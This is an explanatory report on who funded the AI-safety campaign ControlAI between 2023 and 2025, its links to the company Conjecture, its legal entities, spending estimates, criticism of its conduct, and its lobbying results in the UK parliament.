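# The funding of ControlAI, 2023–2025

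## What is ControlAI, and how did it come out of Conjecture?

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti, who previously worked at Conjecture, a London AI company, founded it in Britain in October 2023 and is its chief executive. Its staff meet lawmakers, mainly in the UK but also in the US, Canada and Germany, to explain why they think the technology could wipe out humanity and to ask for public support. According to its *About Us* page, which lists no donors, ControlAI also produces videos and has drafted bills for the UK and the US.

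### What ControlAI asks for

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. A program that outperforms everyone only at chess or only at predicting the shapes of proteins does not qualify.

The argument for banning superintelligence is that nobody knows how to control a system vastly more capable than its makers, so anyone who built one would be risking human extinction. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour accept that no single non-profit could negotiate or enforce such a ban. They want a coalition of countries to do it, strong enough to bring in unwilling countries with "an expensive combination of carrots and sticks". They acknowledge that, at a minimum, general-purpose AI would improve much more slowly and countries would give up economic and military advantages. ControlAI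 deliberately leaves other harms from AI out of its campaigning because its leaders expect a vague public dislike of AI to produce weak laws that would not prevent superintelligence.

UK lawmakers who signed ControlAI's campaign statement agreed that superintelligence is a security threat and that regulation should follow, but they did not endorse an international ban. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reproduces the statement in full. lgonza is a member of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and counts ControlAI staff among its founders. The statement does not mention a prohibition. It cites scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI systems.

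The ban was part of ControlAI's thinking from early on. Around the time of its founding, the organisation ran a poll with YouGov in which 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, as *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported.

### Conjecture and its investors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy was its chief executive until 2026, and Alfour was its chief technology officer. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, an online community that built large language models and gave them away. Two of those models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were the largest open-source releases of their time, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*.

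Conjecture set out to do research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to want what its makers want. In a review of its first two years, it wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment, so it had soon turned to control, which it regarded as a smaller part of the same problem. Its researchers tried several approaches, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and hit months of dead ends. They settled on Cognitive Emulation, which began to take shape in late summer 2022. The goal was to build systems whose abilities have predictable limits, instead of trying to make a fully general AI safe by giving it the right aims.

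Conjecture pursued this work as a business as well as a research programme. It built its own language models and worked on a control layer meant to sit on top of them, and it told prospective customers that companies wanted models that behave predictably. It liked to compare its approach to that of the Wright brothers, who worked out how to steer a glider before they worried about the engine. In its view, other developers were working on making models more powerful, while Conjecture was building complete systems that could be controlled.

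Venture capital paid for it. The launch announcement of April 2022, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, lists these backers "among others":

- Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub
- Daniel Gross, a technology investor
- Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher
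- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a US jury later convicted of fraud

These investors backed Conjecture about eighteen months before ControlAI existed, and the announcement does not identify any of them as a donor to the campaign. If Conjecture later spent its own money on ControlAI, some of their capital could have reached the campaign indirectly, but no published document records such a payment.

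### The founding in October 2023

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's start to October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British government hosted the summit in early November, and governments and AI companies attended. The group's first campaign opposed "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. ControlAI thought these promises would let the companies keep scaling without limit, and it did not want the summit to endorse them.

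Before ControlAI, Miotti was Head of Strategy and Governance at Conjecture, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI*. That article was still awaiting editorial review in spring 2026, so its details should be treated with some caution. ControlAI's own pages consistently refer to a single founder, Miotti.

According to ControlAI's short biography *Gabriel Alfour*, Alfour co-founded Conjecture and "helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI". This is the clearest statement either organisation has made about a link between Conjecture's leadership and ControlAI's founding. The biography does not specify what help Alfour gave, which could have been advice, introductions, working time or money.

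Leahy's role is harder to establish, but ControlAI does not describe him as one of its founders. Its *Connor Leahy* calls him the founder of EleutherAI and Conjecture and the US Executive Director of ControlAI. He was an adviser before taking that post, and an ally from the beginning. In autumn 2023, while still running Conjecture, he worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on artificial general intelligence, and he attended the Bletchley summit. He also had his own contacts. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a critical assessment of Conjecture, Leahy was understood to be doing "a lot of outreach to policymakers in the UK" as the company's chief executive. On this evidence, "adviser and early ally" is a safer description than "co-founder".

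### What Conjecture contributed

People and advice are the only contributions from Conjecture that appear in public documents. Miotti had worked there, as had Adam Shimi, whom Conjecture's launch announcement names among its early staff and whom ControlAI later listed as a policy researcher. Alfour held positions at both organizations at the same time. The Human Podcast's *Conjecture Co-Founder & ControlAI Advisor, Gabe Alfour* introduces him as Conjecture's chief technology officer and an adviser to ControlAI, as does another podcast, Clearer Thinking.

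The two groups also wrote together after Miotti left Conjecture, so his departure was plainly not a break. In 2024, a year after ControlAI's founding, Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell published *The Compendium*, a long public case about the dangers of advanced AI. Alfour announced it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Neither organisation has published a sum that Conjecture gave, lent or spent on ControlAI's behalf, or said whether Conjecture provided office space or went on paying people while they worked for the campaign. Any of these would have been an ordinary way for a company to help a former colleague start a non-profit, and ControlAI must have had resources from somewhere, because it began campaigning in the same month it was formed. But this does not show that Conjecture was the source. Neither Conjecture's *Our Story* nor ControlAI's *About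 Us* mentions the other organisation.

It is just as hard to say when the support stopped, since nobody has announced an end to it. Conjecture was still in business in December 2024, when it published a roadmap for what it called "cognitive software". In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI. Conjecture could give little more as a company after that. By then, almost all the movement of people between the two organisations had been from Conjecture to ControlAI. Of Conjecture's three founders, one now directs ControlAI's American work and another, Alfour, writes with Miotti about ControlAI's strategy and budget.

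### Did a commercial interest lie behind the campaign?

Conjecture, a venture-backed AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign to restrict AI, shared some of their leading people for about two and a half years, so it is fair to ask whose interests the campaign served.

A suspicious reading is that Conjecture had a business reason to help start a campaign against its bigger rivals. ControlAI first targeted the safety policies of the major AI companies, and Conjecture was trying to sell an alternative to the kind of system those companies made. A law that held back the largest models would have hurt OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic much more than Conjecture, a small London firm. A law that required developers to show they could control their systems might even have helped Conjecture, whose whole pitch was control.

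There are decent grounds for doubting it. Conjecture worked on controlling AI, but it also made language models, or in its words, "we make the necessary LLM 'engines' as well". The ban that Miotti and his co-authors describe would slow all general-purpose AI, and a start-up funded by venture capital does not obviously gain from a slower industry. Leahy also eventually left the business for the campaign, though this is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, since a company that was closing anyway would have made that choice easier. The simpler explanation is that a few people who believed advanced AI was uncontrollable tried two remedies, a technical one at Conjecture and a political one at ControlAI, and kept going with the second.

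A complaint about disclosure is stronger than one about motive. When a non-profit tells a lawmaker that AI companies cannot be trusted to write their own rules, it matters whether another AI company helped set up that non-profit, and on what terms. ControlAI's biographies of Leahy and Alfour now mention Conjecture, which makes the personal ties public, but any financial terms remain undisclosed. ControlAI could resolve most of the complaint by publishing a figure for Conjecture's support in the first few months, which would take little effort.

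### The two legal entities

ControlAI is a trading name of the British company Secure Future Research Ltd, according to ControlAI's *Privacy Policy*. Its accounts are listed under Secure Future Research.

Secure Future Research is a private company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a small fixed sum if it is wound up. Because it has no shares to sell, outside money has to arrive as a gift, a loan, a grant or payment for services, whereas Conjecture's backers could hope for a return. The company is not a registered charity. Charitable status was probably never available to it, because an organisation that exists to change the law cannot be a charity in England and Wales, and changing the law is ControlAI's central aim. Donors don't get the tax relief that gifts to charities attract, but the organisation can campaign without the limits that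 charity law places on political work.

The American arm is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for non-profits that may lobby without the limits set for charities. Gifts to it are not tax deductible. It does not have to make its donors' names public, which makes its funding harder to trace.

The German parliament's register of lobbyists (Bundestag, 2026) shows that a British company, Secure Future Research, funded an organisation in Washington linked to ControlAI. The organisation has been on the register since January 2026, with ControlAI's e-mail address and Miotti as its only named lobbyist. It declared gifts totalling between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. Secure Future Research was the only large donor it named, and its unrestricted gift fell in the same band, so the company must have supplied more than nine-tenths of the total. The organisation reported no spending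 on lobbying for the period, but that figure covers only the activity Germany requires lobbyists to register, not ControlAI's meetings in Congress.

The sum is small, and the entry doesn't show where Secure Future Research got the money. It does show that in 2025 funding went from the British company to the American one.

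## Who has funded ControlAI, and what do public records show?

The public evidence does not identify any outside donor to ControlAI. The only donor in an official record is ControlAI's own British company, which gave money to the American organisation. Reports have linked the campaign to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a lot of work on AI risk, but ControlAI does not appear on the most obvious grant lists to check for his donations.

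### What ControlAI says about its donors

In an April 2026 appeal for funding for ControlAI, Miotti and colleagues asked to hear from major donors and philanthropic institutions, and from anyone who could introduce them to one. Individuals considering a gift of $100,000 or more could also write, as long as the gift would not significantly affect their own finances. They told smaller donors, "We're currently not set up to receive smaller donations," and suggested looking at ControlAI's job vacancies instead.

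ControlAI's privacy notice for supporters also offers weak evidence that the campaign does not rely on small online donations. The notice covers contact details, political opinions and website use, but not card or bank details, and the only outside firm it describes prints and posts supporters' letters. A campaign that relied on such donations would probably mention payments somewhere, but this notice deals with updates and marketing, and a separate one could cover donors.

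ControlAI probably depends on a small number of people or institutions for funding, although 180,000 people subscribe to its mailing list. Such a group can lose much of its budget if one donor stops giving, and a large donor may expect a say in strategy. There is no sign that any donor has tried to influence ControlAI's strategy, but outsiders can't judge the risk without knowing who the donors are.

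The $100,000 minimum applies to 2026, so it does not show how much anyone gave in 2023, when ControlAI was new and may have welcomed much smaller sums. The appeal does not name past donors or give ControlAI's current income. It describes the organisation as "underfunded" for its goals, which could be true of almost any budget. A reported £1 million fundraising round should be treated as unconfirmed, because it appears in neither the appeal nor the *About Us* page.

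### What British accounts can and cannot show

ControlAI files its accounts under its registered name, Secure Future Research Ltd, at Companies House, the official register of British companies. Anyone can read them for free. The register also lists a company's directors, anyone with significant control over it, and its date of incorporation, which would show whether ControlAI's company already existed when the campaign began in October 2023. A private company normally has nine months after the end of its financial year to file, so accounts for every year ending in 2025 or earlier were due by the end of September 2026.

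These accounts give limited information about funding because the law lets small companies leave a lot out. For most of the period, a company counted as small if it met two of three tests: turnover of no more than £10.2 million, assets of no more than £5.1 million, and no more than 50 employees. The government raised the two financial limits in April 2025. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff that year, so it needed to meet only one of the financial tests.

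A small company must file a balance sheet and state its average number of employees, but it does not have to publish its profit and loss account, which shows income and spending. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 provides for small companies to file that account too, but the requirement was not in force for the 2023 to 2025 accounts. Secure Future Research's accounts therefore do not show how much it raised, unless it chose to file more than the minimum.

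The balance sheet still shows roughly how much income exceeded or fell short of spending over a year, because a non-profit has no shareholders to pay and the difference goes into or comes out of its reserves. For example, if reserves rose from £200,000 to £500,000, the organisation took in about £300,000 more than it spent. It might have raised £800,000 and spent £500,000, or raised £3 million and spent £2.7 million. The number of employees helps narrow the range, because a rough wage bill gives a minimum for spending. It doesn't help estimate spending on advertising, which can cost a great deal and needs few staff.

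The creditors figure on a balance sheet is the money a company owes. It can include unpaid bills and loans, and sometimes grants paid in advance for later work. If Conjecture had lent ControlAI money in its first months, the loan would have been part of this figure until ControlAI repaid it, but the balance sheet would not normally have named the lender. A large figure would be a reason to ask ControlAI what it included, but it would not prove that Conjecture or anyone else had lent it money.

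ControlAI would not have to name its donors even in full accounts, which would record gifts as income, by amount and perhaps by type. The figures for assets, creditors and staff have to come from the register because ControlAI does not give them in its appeal or on its *About Us* page.

### The American organisation

The German Bundestag's lobbying register contains more about ControlAI's donors than British law requires it to disclose. Organisations on the register must name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the year's total donations. For February to December 2025, the Washington organisation linked to ControlAI named only Secure Future Research as a donor.

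The bands in the entry leave less than €10,000 in total for all other donors. A gift of $100,000, the kind of sum the 2026 appeal asks for, was worth well over €80,000 throughout 2025, so nobody outside ControlAI gave that much directly to the Washington organisation. Whoever funded its work in those eleven months either gave to the British company first or paid the bills some other way.

The organisation also declared that it had received no public grants above €10,000 and that it lobbied only on its own behalf. These declarations make a hidden government grant to the Washington organisation unlikely. They don't show who gave to the British company, because the German rule covers an organisation's direct donors but not those who funded them.

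American tax records would probably add little. A 501(c)(4) with substantial income files an annual return, Form 990, which shows total revenue, spending and senior staff pay. Organisations with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter version. If the Washington organisation is ControlAI's 501(c)(4), as seems likely, its declared gifts for 2025 were small enough for the short form. With the usual extension, a return for calendar year 2025 was due in November 2026, and the organisation must show it to anyone who asks.

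The return would give an official total in dollars, which could be used to check the German figure. It would not name the donors. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to report its donors' names to the IRS, though it must keep them on file.

### Is Jaan Tallinn a donor?

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that publishes its results. He is an obvious possible funder of ControlAI because he has publicly expressed concern about extinction from AI for years and funds many groups that share this concern. That is a reason to check the fund's published grants, but it isn't evidence that he funded ControlAI.

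The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how the programme decides on grants. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and revised their estimates after discussion. Tallinn chose how much to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated ways of dividing the money, and he could adjust the final amounts. A grant from this round is therefore Tallinn's own money, given with his approval, though others did most of the assessment.

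Recommended grants in the 2025 round totalled $34.33 million. Neither ControlAI nor Secure Future Research is on the list. The similarly named Secure AI Project, which was to receive $383,000, is a different organisation.

ControlAI's absence is somewhat informative because the round supported groups that do similar work. The fund recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which, like ControlAI's American arm, is a 501(c)(4). It also recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that also wants to stop the development of superintelligence, with most of the money conditional on other donors giving too. So the fund has no general objection to political advocacy on AI or to ControlAI's cause.

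ControlAI is also unlikely to have received a grant that was listed only under another organization's name. Many small projects have no legal entity of their own and receive money through an established charity, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both the project and the charity in such cases. For example, it lists the Hack Foundation as the recipient of the AI Policy Institute's grant.

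ControlAI is not among the grantees of the fund's 2024 round either. Neither list covers the last three months of 2023, when ControlAI was starting up and its funding is least clear. The 2025 list carries a warning that it contains "most of" the recommendations and that more may follow. It includes only successful applicants, so it does not show whether ControlAI applied.

Tallinn can also give outside the fund. The research group Epoch AI's *Our funding* page records $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025, separately from its grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch AI does not appear on the fund's lists for 2024 or 2025, so those lists do not include all of Tallinn's donations.

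That gift came from a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity holds and from which the donor recommends payments. Such funds give mainly to charities, and ControlAI is not a charity in either country, so a personal gift to ControlAI would more likely have been made directly. A private person's direct payment to a British company does not appear on any public list unless the giver or the recipient publishes it.

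The fund's 2024 grantees included Longview Philanthropy and Manifund, which both pass money on to other groups. Nothing in the public record connects either organisation to ControlAI. If an intermediary like these had supported ControlAI, some of the money might originally have been Tallinn's, but calling him ControlAI's donor would be misleading if the intermediary had chosen the recipient.

Tallinn may have given money to ControlAI personally, but this is unconfirmed. Confirming it would require a statement from him or ControlAI, or a record of the payment.

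### Should ControlAI have to name its donors?

Critics of AI-risk lobbying in Britain object that a few wealthy people pay for it and that the public cannot find out who they are. The complaint fits ControlAI fairly well. It asks for gifts that only wealthy people and institutions can make, and it does not publish their names. But British law does not require it to. Several sets of rules come close to the subject, and each leaves this kind of funding out:

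- The register of consultant lobbyists, created by a 2014 act, covers people paid to lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client. Staff who lobby for their own employer do not have to join it, and meetings with ordinary MPs and peers do not count.
- Electoral law makes campaign groups report large donations if they spend enough on trying to influence how people vote in the period before an election. Asking sitting lawmakers to sign a statement would not normally qualify.
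- MPs and peers must register gifts and payments that they receive themselves. They don't have to report who funds an organisation that briefs them.
- The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, covers political work done at the direction of a foreign state. A private donor who happens to live abroad falls outside it.

Government departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. These would show that a minister had met ControlAI, but not who funded ControlAI.

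If ControlAI had been a charity in England and Wales, it would have had to publish its total income, but it generally would not have had to name its donors.

The same gaps also benefit the AI companies that ControlAI campaigns against, whose own staff can lobby ministers without joining the register of consultant lobbyists. But a lawmaker who meets someone from Google knows where the company's money comes from and what it stands to gain, while one who meets someone from ControlAI learns what the organisation wants but cannot check whether a donor has a financial stake in the outcome, such as shares in an AI company that new rules would help or hurt.

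Neither ControlAI's appeal nor its *About Us* page explains why it does not name its donors. Donors can have respectable reasons for staying private, such as modesty or not wanting other groups to ask them for money. Miotti and colleagues describe personal attacks as a common tactic in political fights, and a donor to a controversial campaign might reasonably fear them. ControlAI is open about much else, including its aims and the names of lawmakers who support its statement.

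The silence is especially awkward for ControlAI because Miotti and colleagues list "honesty, openness, and democracy" as principles they follow, and they blame AI experts for not being open about their fears. Epoch AI, a non-profit in the same field, publishes donors' names and the dates and amounts of their gifts, including gifts from private individuals. ControlAI turns away gifts below $100,000, so it is unlikely to have many donors to list. If some past donors gave on condition of anonymity, it could publish the amounts without the names and ask future donors to accept disclosure.

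## What did ControlAI spend its money on between 2023 and 2025?

ControlAI spent its money on staff, advertising, online tools and paid work with video creators, but it has not published a total or the cost of any single campaign. The only payment on public record is its British company's 2025 gift to the Washington organisation. ControlAI's activities are the best evidence of its other spending, and they can be used to roughly estimate what it spent on advertising.

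### Three short campaigns

Between October 2023 and mid-2024, ControlAI ran three campaigns: one around the Bletchley summit, one on the EU's AI Act and one against deepfakes. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that ControlAI started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and that these covered extinction risk along with many other things. He does not say that a donor asked for any of the topics.

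Leahy was the best-known ally of the Bletchley campaign against responsible scaling policies. The YouGov poll from around the same time was probably among the first work ControlAI paid an outside firm to do.

In late 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. ControlAI presumably wanted the Act to keep those rules, since these models worried it most. In later accounts, its leaders mention the campaign but do not set out its demands or name its partners.

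The deepfakes campaign is better documented. ControlAI wanted a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. It warned on its campaign page that anyone could make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice, and that people used them for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment. Miotti argued for a ban in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in February 2024. ControlAI lists a Scottish Parliament motion from later that month that endorsed the campaign. It also lists the British government's announcement of a crackdown on people who create deepfakes, but that doesn't show that ControlAI brought the policy about.

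ControlAI describes its campaigns as "digital and physical", which suggests it bought some advertising, but it has not given an advertising figure for any of these three.

### Why ControlAI narrowed its focus

Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has campaigned only on extinction risk from superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues say that the deepfakes campaign was sincere and that they are proud of it, but that they later decided a campaign with many causes would fail. They cite environmental groups as a warning. In their view, these groups took in anyone with warm feelings about nature, became tied to anti-capitalist politics and ended up opposing nuclear power and carbon capture, which would have helped with climate change. ControlAI now treats it as a failure if its staff spend time on job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons.

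Alfour adds that ControlAI had been getting bad advice. Experts in AI policy had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and some recommended talking about "current issues" instead. In his view, most politicians had never heard the argument about extinction, so nobody knew whether they would reject it.

The change began with two publications in October 2024. Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing superintelligence, and he, Leahy, Alfour and others published *The Compendium*. ControlAI says it began briefing lawmakers that November.

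### The charge of deception

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI risk debate. Around mid-2026, he accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of deliberately conflating extinction risk with other issues to win political battles. That wording comes from Amadori, a ControlAI employee and co-author of its budget plan, who quoted the accusation to rebut it.

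Deepfakes are Habryka's main example. In an earlier exchange with Alfour, he called the campaign page misleading because he thought it exaggerated the danger and relied on cherry-picked statistics. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mostly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour replied that most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent, whatever they think about extinction. He said the full arguments were in an accompanying report, and that Habryka had never sent him a rebuttal.

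Habryka's other example is Alfour's private request to delete some comments under a LessWrong post by an OpenAI employee, which the two discuss in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. One comment compared OpenAI to the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Habryka considered this legitimate criticism, while Alfour said he had mainly wanted the insults gone. Amadori, who was not involved, argues that one private request about moderation cannot outweigh years of public work on extinction risk. The episode is also weak evidence about ControlAI, since it seems to date from before the organisation existed, although Amadori puts it in 2023.

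Miotti answered the main charge with a list of occasions on which ControlAI's leaders had spoken publicly about extinction. The list starts with Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023 and includes newspaper articles, television interviews and testimony to the Canadian parliament. Miotti also asked his critics to name specific misdeeds and give sources.

The list is good evidence against the claim that ControlAI hid its fear of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about deepfakes. Miotti offers it only as a selection, but it has no dated entry between October 2023 and October 2024, the year in which ControlAI ran the deepfakes campaign. Talking openly about extinction elsewhere also doesn't show why ControlAI chose deepfakes. Alfour's remark about funding gives Habryka some support, because it suggests that ControlAI had another reason for choosing its early topics besides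 the topics themselves. But a new organisation does not deceive anyone just by picking causes partly to get started financially. "Consistently" is also hard to defend, because ControlAI has been asking lawmakers since late 2024 to sign a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence.

### From a cold email to a speech

In March 2025 ControlAI launched the Direct Institutional Plan, which Alfour says he originated. Staff had already been briefing lawmakers for about four months, so the plan was mostly a name for existing work. It is based on his view that ignorance is the obstacle. ControlAI writes to politicians it has never met, asks for a meeting and tells them outright that superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas many policy groups first try to become respectable and wait for an idea to become acceptable.

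At the end of the briefing, staff ask the lawmaker to publicly support the campaign statement. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from each stage to the next and tries to improve the weakest stage. The statement suits this approach because signatures are easy to count and each one makes it a little easier for the next lawmaker to sign.

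Once signatures were coming in, ControlAI added a harder target. It now also counts speeches, articles and major media interviews in which a lawmaker it has already briefed explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence.

The method is cheap because it does not depend on well-connected lobbyists. According to Miotti, the people who started ControlAI's work with lawmakers in each country had no insider networks and at most a few years' experience in policy. A single employee with no policy background ran the Canadian programme, and only one person briefed Congress for most of the first five months of that work.

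Numerical targets can also distort the work, since someone told to raise a count may focus on whoever signs most readily. When a LessWrong reader raised this concern, Amadori replied that ControlAI had changed its targets before to better reflect what it cared about. The second target partly guards against this, because giving a speech about extinction takes more conviction than signing.

### Staff, online tools and advertising

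ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and wages were probably its largest cost. Its *About Us* page names nine people, five of whom work on policy. The others are Miotti, a head of advocacy, an operations lead and a campaigns strategist.

ControlAI has not published its wage bill. Miotti and colleagues say that many staff could earn much more elsewhere, and that a $50 million budget would improve pay only slightly, to between $100,000 and $200,000 for people working on public awareness. Assuming an average cost of $100,000 per employee in 2025, including taxes and pension, a team of 14 would have cost $1.4 million.

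Staff spend part of their time on online tools that help people write to their representatives. By April 2026, more than 30,000 people, most of them in the US, had used the tools to send over 200,000 messages about superintelligence. When ControlAI emails its 180,000 subscribers a request like this, about 2% of them, or roughly 3,600 people, act on it. Another 2,000 or so have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks for the campaign. On its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI credits these messages with part of its support in the British parliament. Once the tools exist, each extra message costs very little, so the main expense is finding people to send them.

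ControlAI does this largely through advertising. It has not disclosed its advertising budget, but Miotti and colleagues give enough figures for a rough estimate. They put ControlAI's current reach at about 200 million paid and unpaid impressions, where an impression is one showing of an advert or post to one person. They also say that YouTube impressions cost about $9 per thousand on average, within a range of about $3 to $23.

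If ControlAI had paid for its entire reach of 200 million, it would have spent $1.8 million at the average price, or $600,000 at the lowest price in the range. Some of that reach was free, so the true figure would be lower at either price.

The estimate is loose because the reach figure dates from April 2026 and Miotti and colleagues do not specify the period it covers. If it covers roughly a year, the assumed wages and advertising at the average price would together come to at most $3.2 million, not counting polling, lawyers, offices, travel and creators.

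Amadori wrote in 2026 that ControlAI could grow a hundredfold, which hints at a larger sum. The largest budgets in the plan are $500 million and $1 billion, and a hundredth of those is $5 million to $10 million. But he was making a quick comparison with the AI industry's lobbying, not reporting a budget, and ControlAI may have grown since 2025.

### Payments to video creators

ControlAI pays video creators because few people watch its own videos. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of an April Washington Post report, reports that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. By comparison, one paid YouTube collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, a popular science channel run by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

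By April 2026 ControlAI had worked with creators on 14 collaborations, some paid and some unpaid. Its partners included Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated films about science and philosophy. Videos by Siliconversations, a much smaller channel, led to about 2,000 emails to politicians from 80,000 views, more emails than one of the Rational Animations collaborations produced.

ControlAI has not published what it paid for any of these videos. The nearest comparison is with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit with similar concerns, which planned to spend $100,000 a month on a programme for creators. ControlAI has also supported newcomers from the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for people who make videos about AI. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* lists ControlAI among the groups that gave fellows funding, contracts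 or partnerships afterwards. The first group of fellows finished in 2026, so this spending probably falls after 2025.

The Post presented the payments as part of a wider effort by AI-safety groups to spread warnings through influencers. It reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity. It also quoted Merve Hickok, head of the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, who thinks that funding for rival camps has polarised the debate and drawn attention away from civil rights. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Neither Hickok nor Sacks singled out ControlAI.

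Miotti told the Post that the public knows far too little about the issue and that many people, including him, get their information from creators. Green said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews he had done, some with critics of AI hype. He added that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship evidently did not require him to agree with ControlAI in public. The sponsorship bought ControlAI access to an audience that trusts a science channel. Those viewers can learn that ControlAI paid for the episode, but not how much it paid or who gave it the money.

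## What did the money achieve, and does the case for more hold up?

ControlAI's clearest result is a list of more than 110 British lawmakers who publicly agree that superintelligence is a security threat. It also supported two peers who led House of Lords debates on superintelligence, and in 2026 it drafted a bill to ban the technology in the UK, which the government has refused to back. Its leaders think $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban. The results so far are mostly real, but they are weak evidence for that estimate.

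### The results ControlAI claims

Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) covers December 2024 to January 2026. In their April 2026 funding appeal, Miotti and colleagues updated the number of supporters and added a count of public declarations.

| Result | Date | What ControlAI counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 110 UK supporters | January 2026 (120 by April) | Lawmakers who publicly support the campaign statement |
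| About 1 in 2 sign after a briefing | January 2026 | UK lawmakers who did not already support the campaign |
| 21 public declarations | April 2026 | UK speeches, articles and major interviews on extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, by lawmakers ControlAI had briefed |
| Two House of Lords debates | 8 and 29 January 2026 | Debates that ControlAI believes it prompted |

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* publicly names 120 supporters: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Those 32, more than a quarter of the "UK lawmakers", have no vote at Westminster, and the 44 MPs make up about 7% of the House of Commons. By 5 May 2026 the total had reached 125, according to lgonza, whose group works with ControlAI.

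The one-in-two figure leaves out lawmakers who signed without a meeting, which is a sensible way to measure whether briefings persuade people. But ControlAI wrote to every UK lawmaker, and those who agreed to a meeting about human extinction were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored the email. The rate could well fall as ControlAI briefs the rest.

ControlAI's growth in supporters has already slowed, from roughly eight a month up to January 2026 to no more than about five a month from then until early May. On 30 July Fortune (2026) gave the total as "more than 125". The slowdown may only mean that staff had moved on to harder work, such as drafting legislation.

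The briefings were still cheap. lgonza reports that about three full-time advisers worked on the UK. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they would have cost about $400,000 over sixteen months, or $3,200 per supporter, excluding managers, advertising and online tools.

lgonza also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it one of the fastest. The closest match is Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and has gained about 45 MPs and peers a year. ControlAI's rate was 94 a year, or 70 without the members of devolved legislatures, whom Zero Hour's total does not include. That is still faster, but Zero Hour asks for support for a specific bill. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI lists.

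### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

To sign the statement, a lawmaker sends ControlAI what it calls "a quick email" and lets it publish their name and photograph. Signing does not commit them to a vote, a speech or a ban. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised the binding regulation that the statement asks for, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what their party promised. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page by the Christian campaigning charity CARE, quotes the manifesto.

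lgonza rates this as a "high" level of commitment, the same as Zero Hour's, which seems generous. Signing does have some cost, since it puts a politician's name next to a warning about human extinction, and few politicians anywhere had done that before 2024. But it is a much smaller step than backing a ban.

Support for ControlAI's campaign can be mistaken for support for a ban on superintelligence. In the Lords on 29 January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, then listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among its proposals. Both statements were accurate, but listeners could have concluded that all of those parliamentarians had endorsed a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and fellow supporter, was more careful in an article for PoliticsHome, describing the coalition as supporting ControlAI's call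 for binding regulation.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Both debates were "questions for short debate", which end without a vote. A peer puts a question to the government, others speak for a few minutes each and a minister replies.

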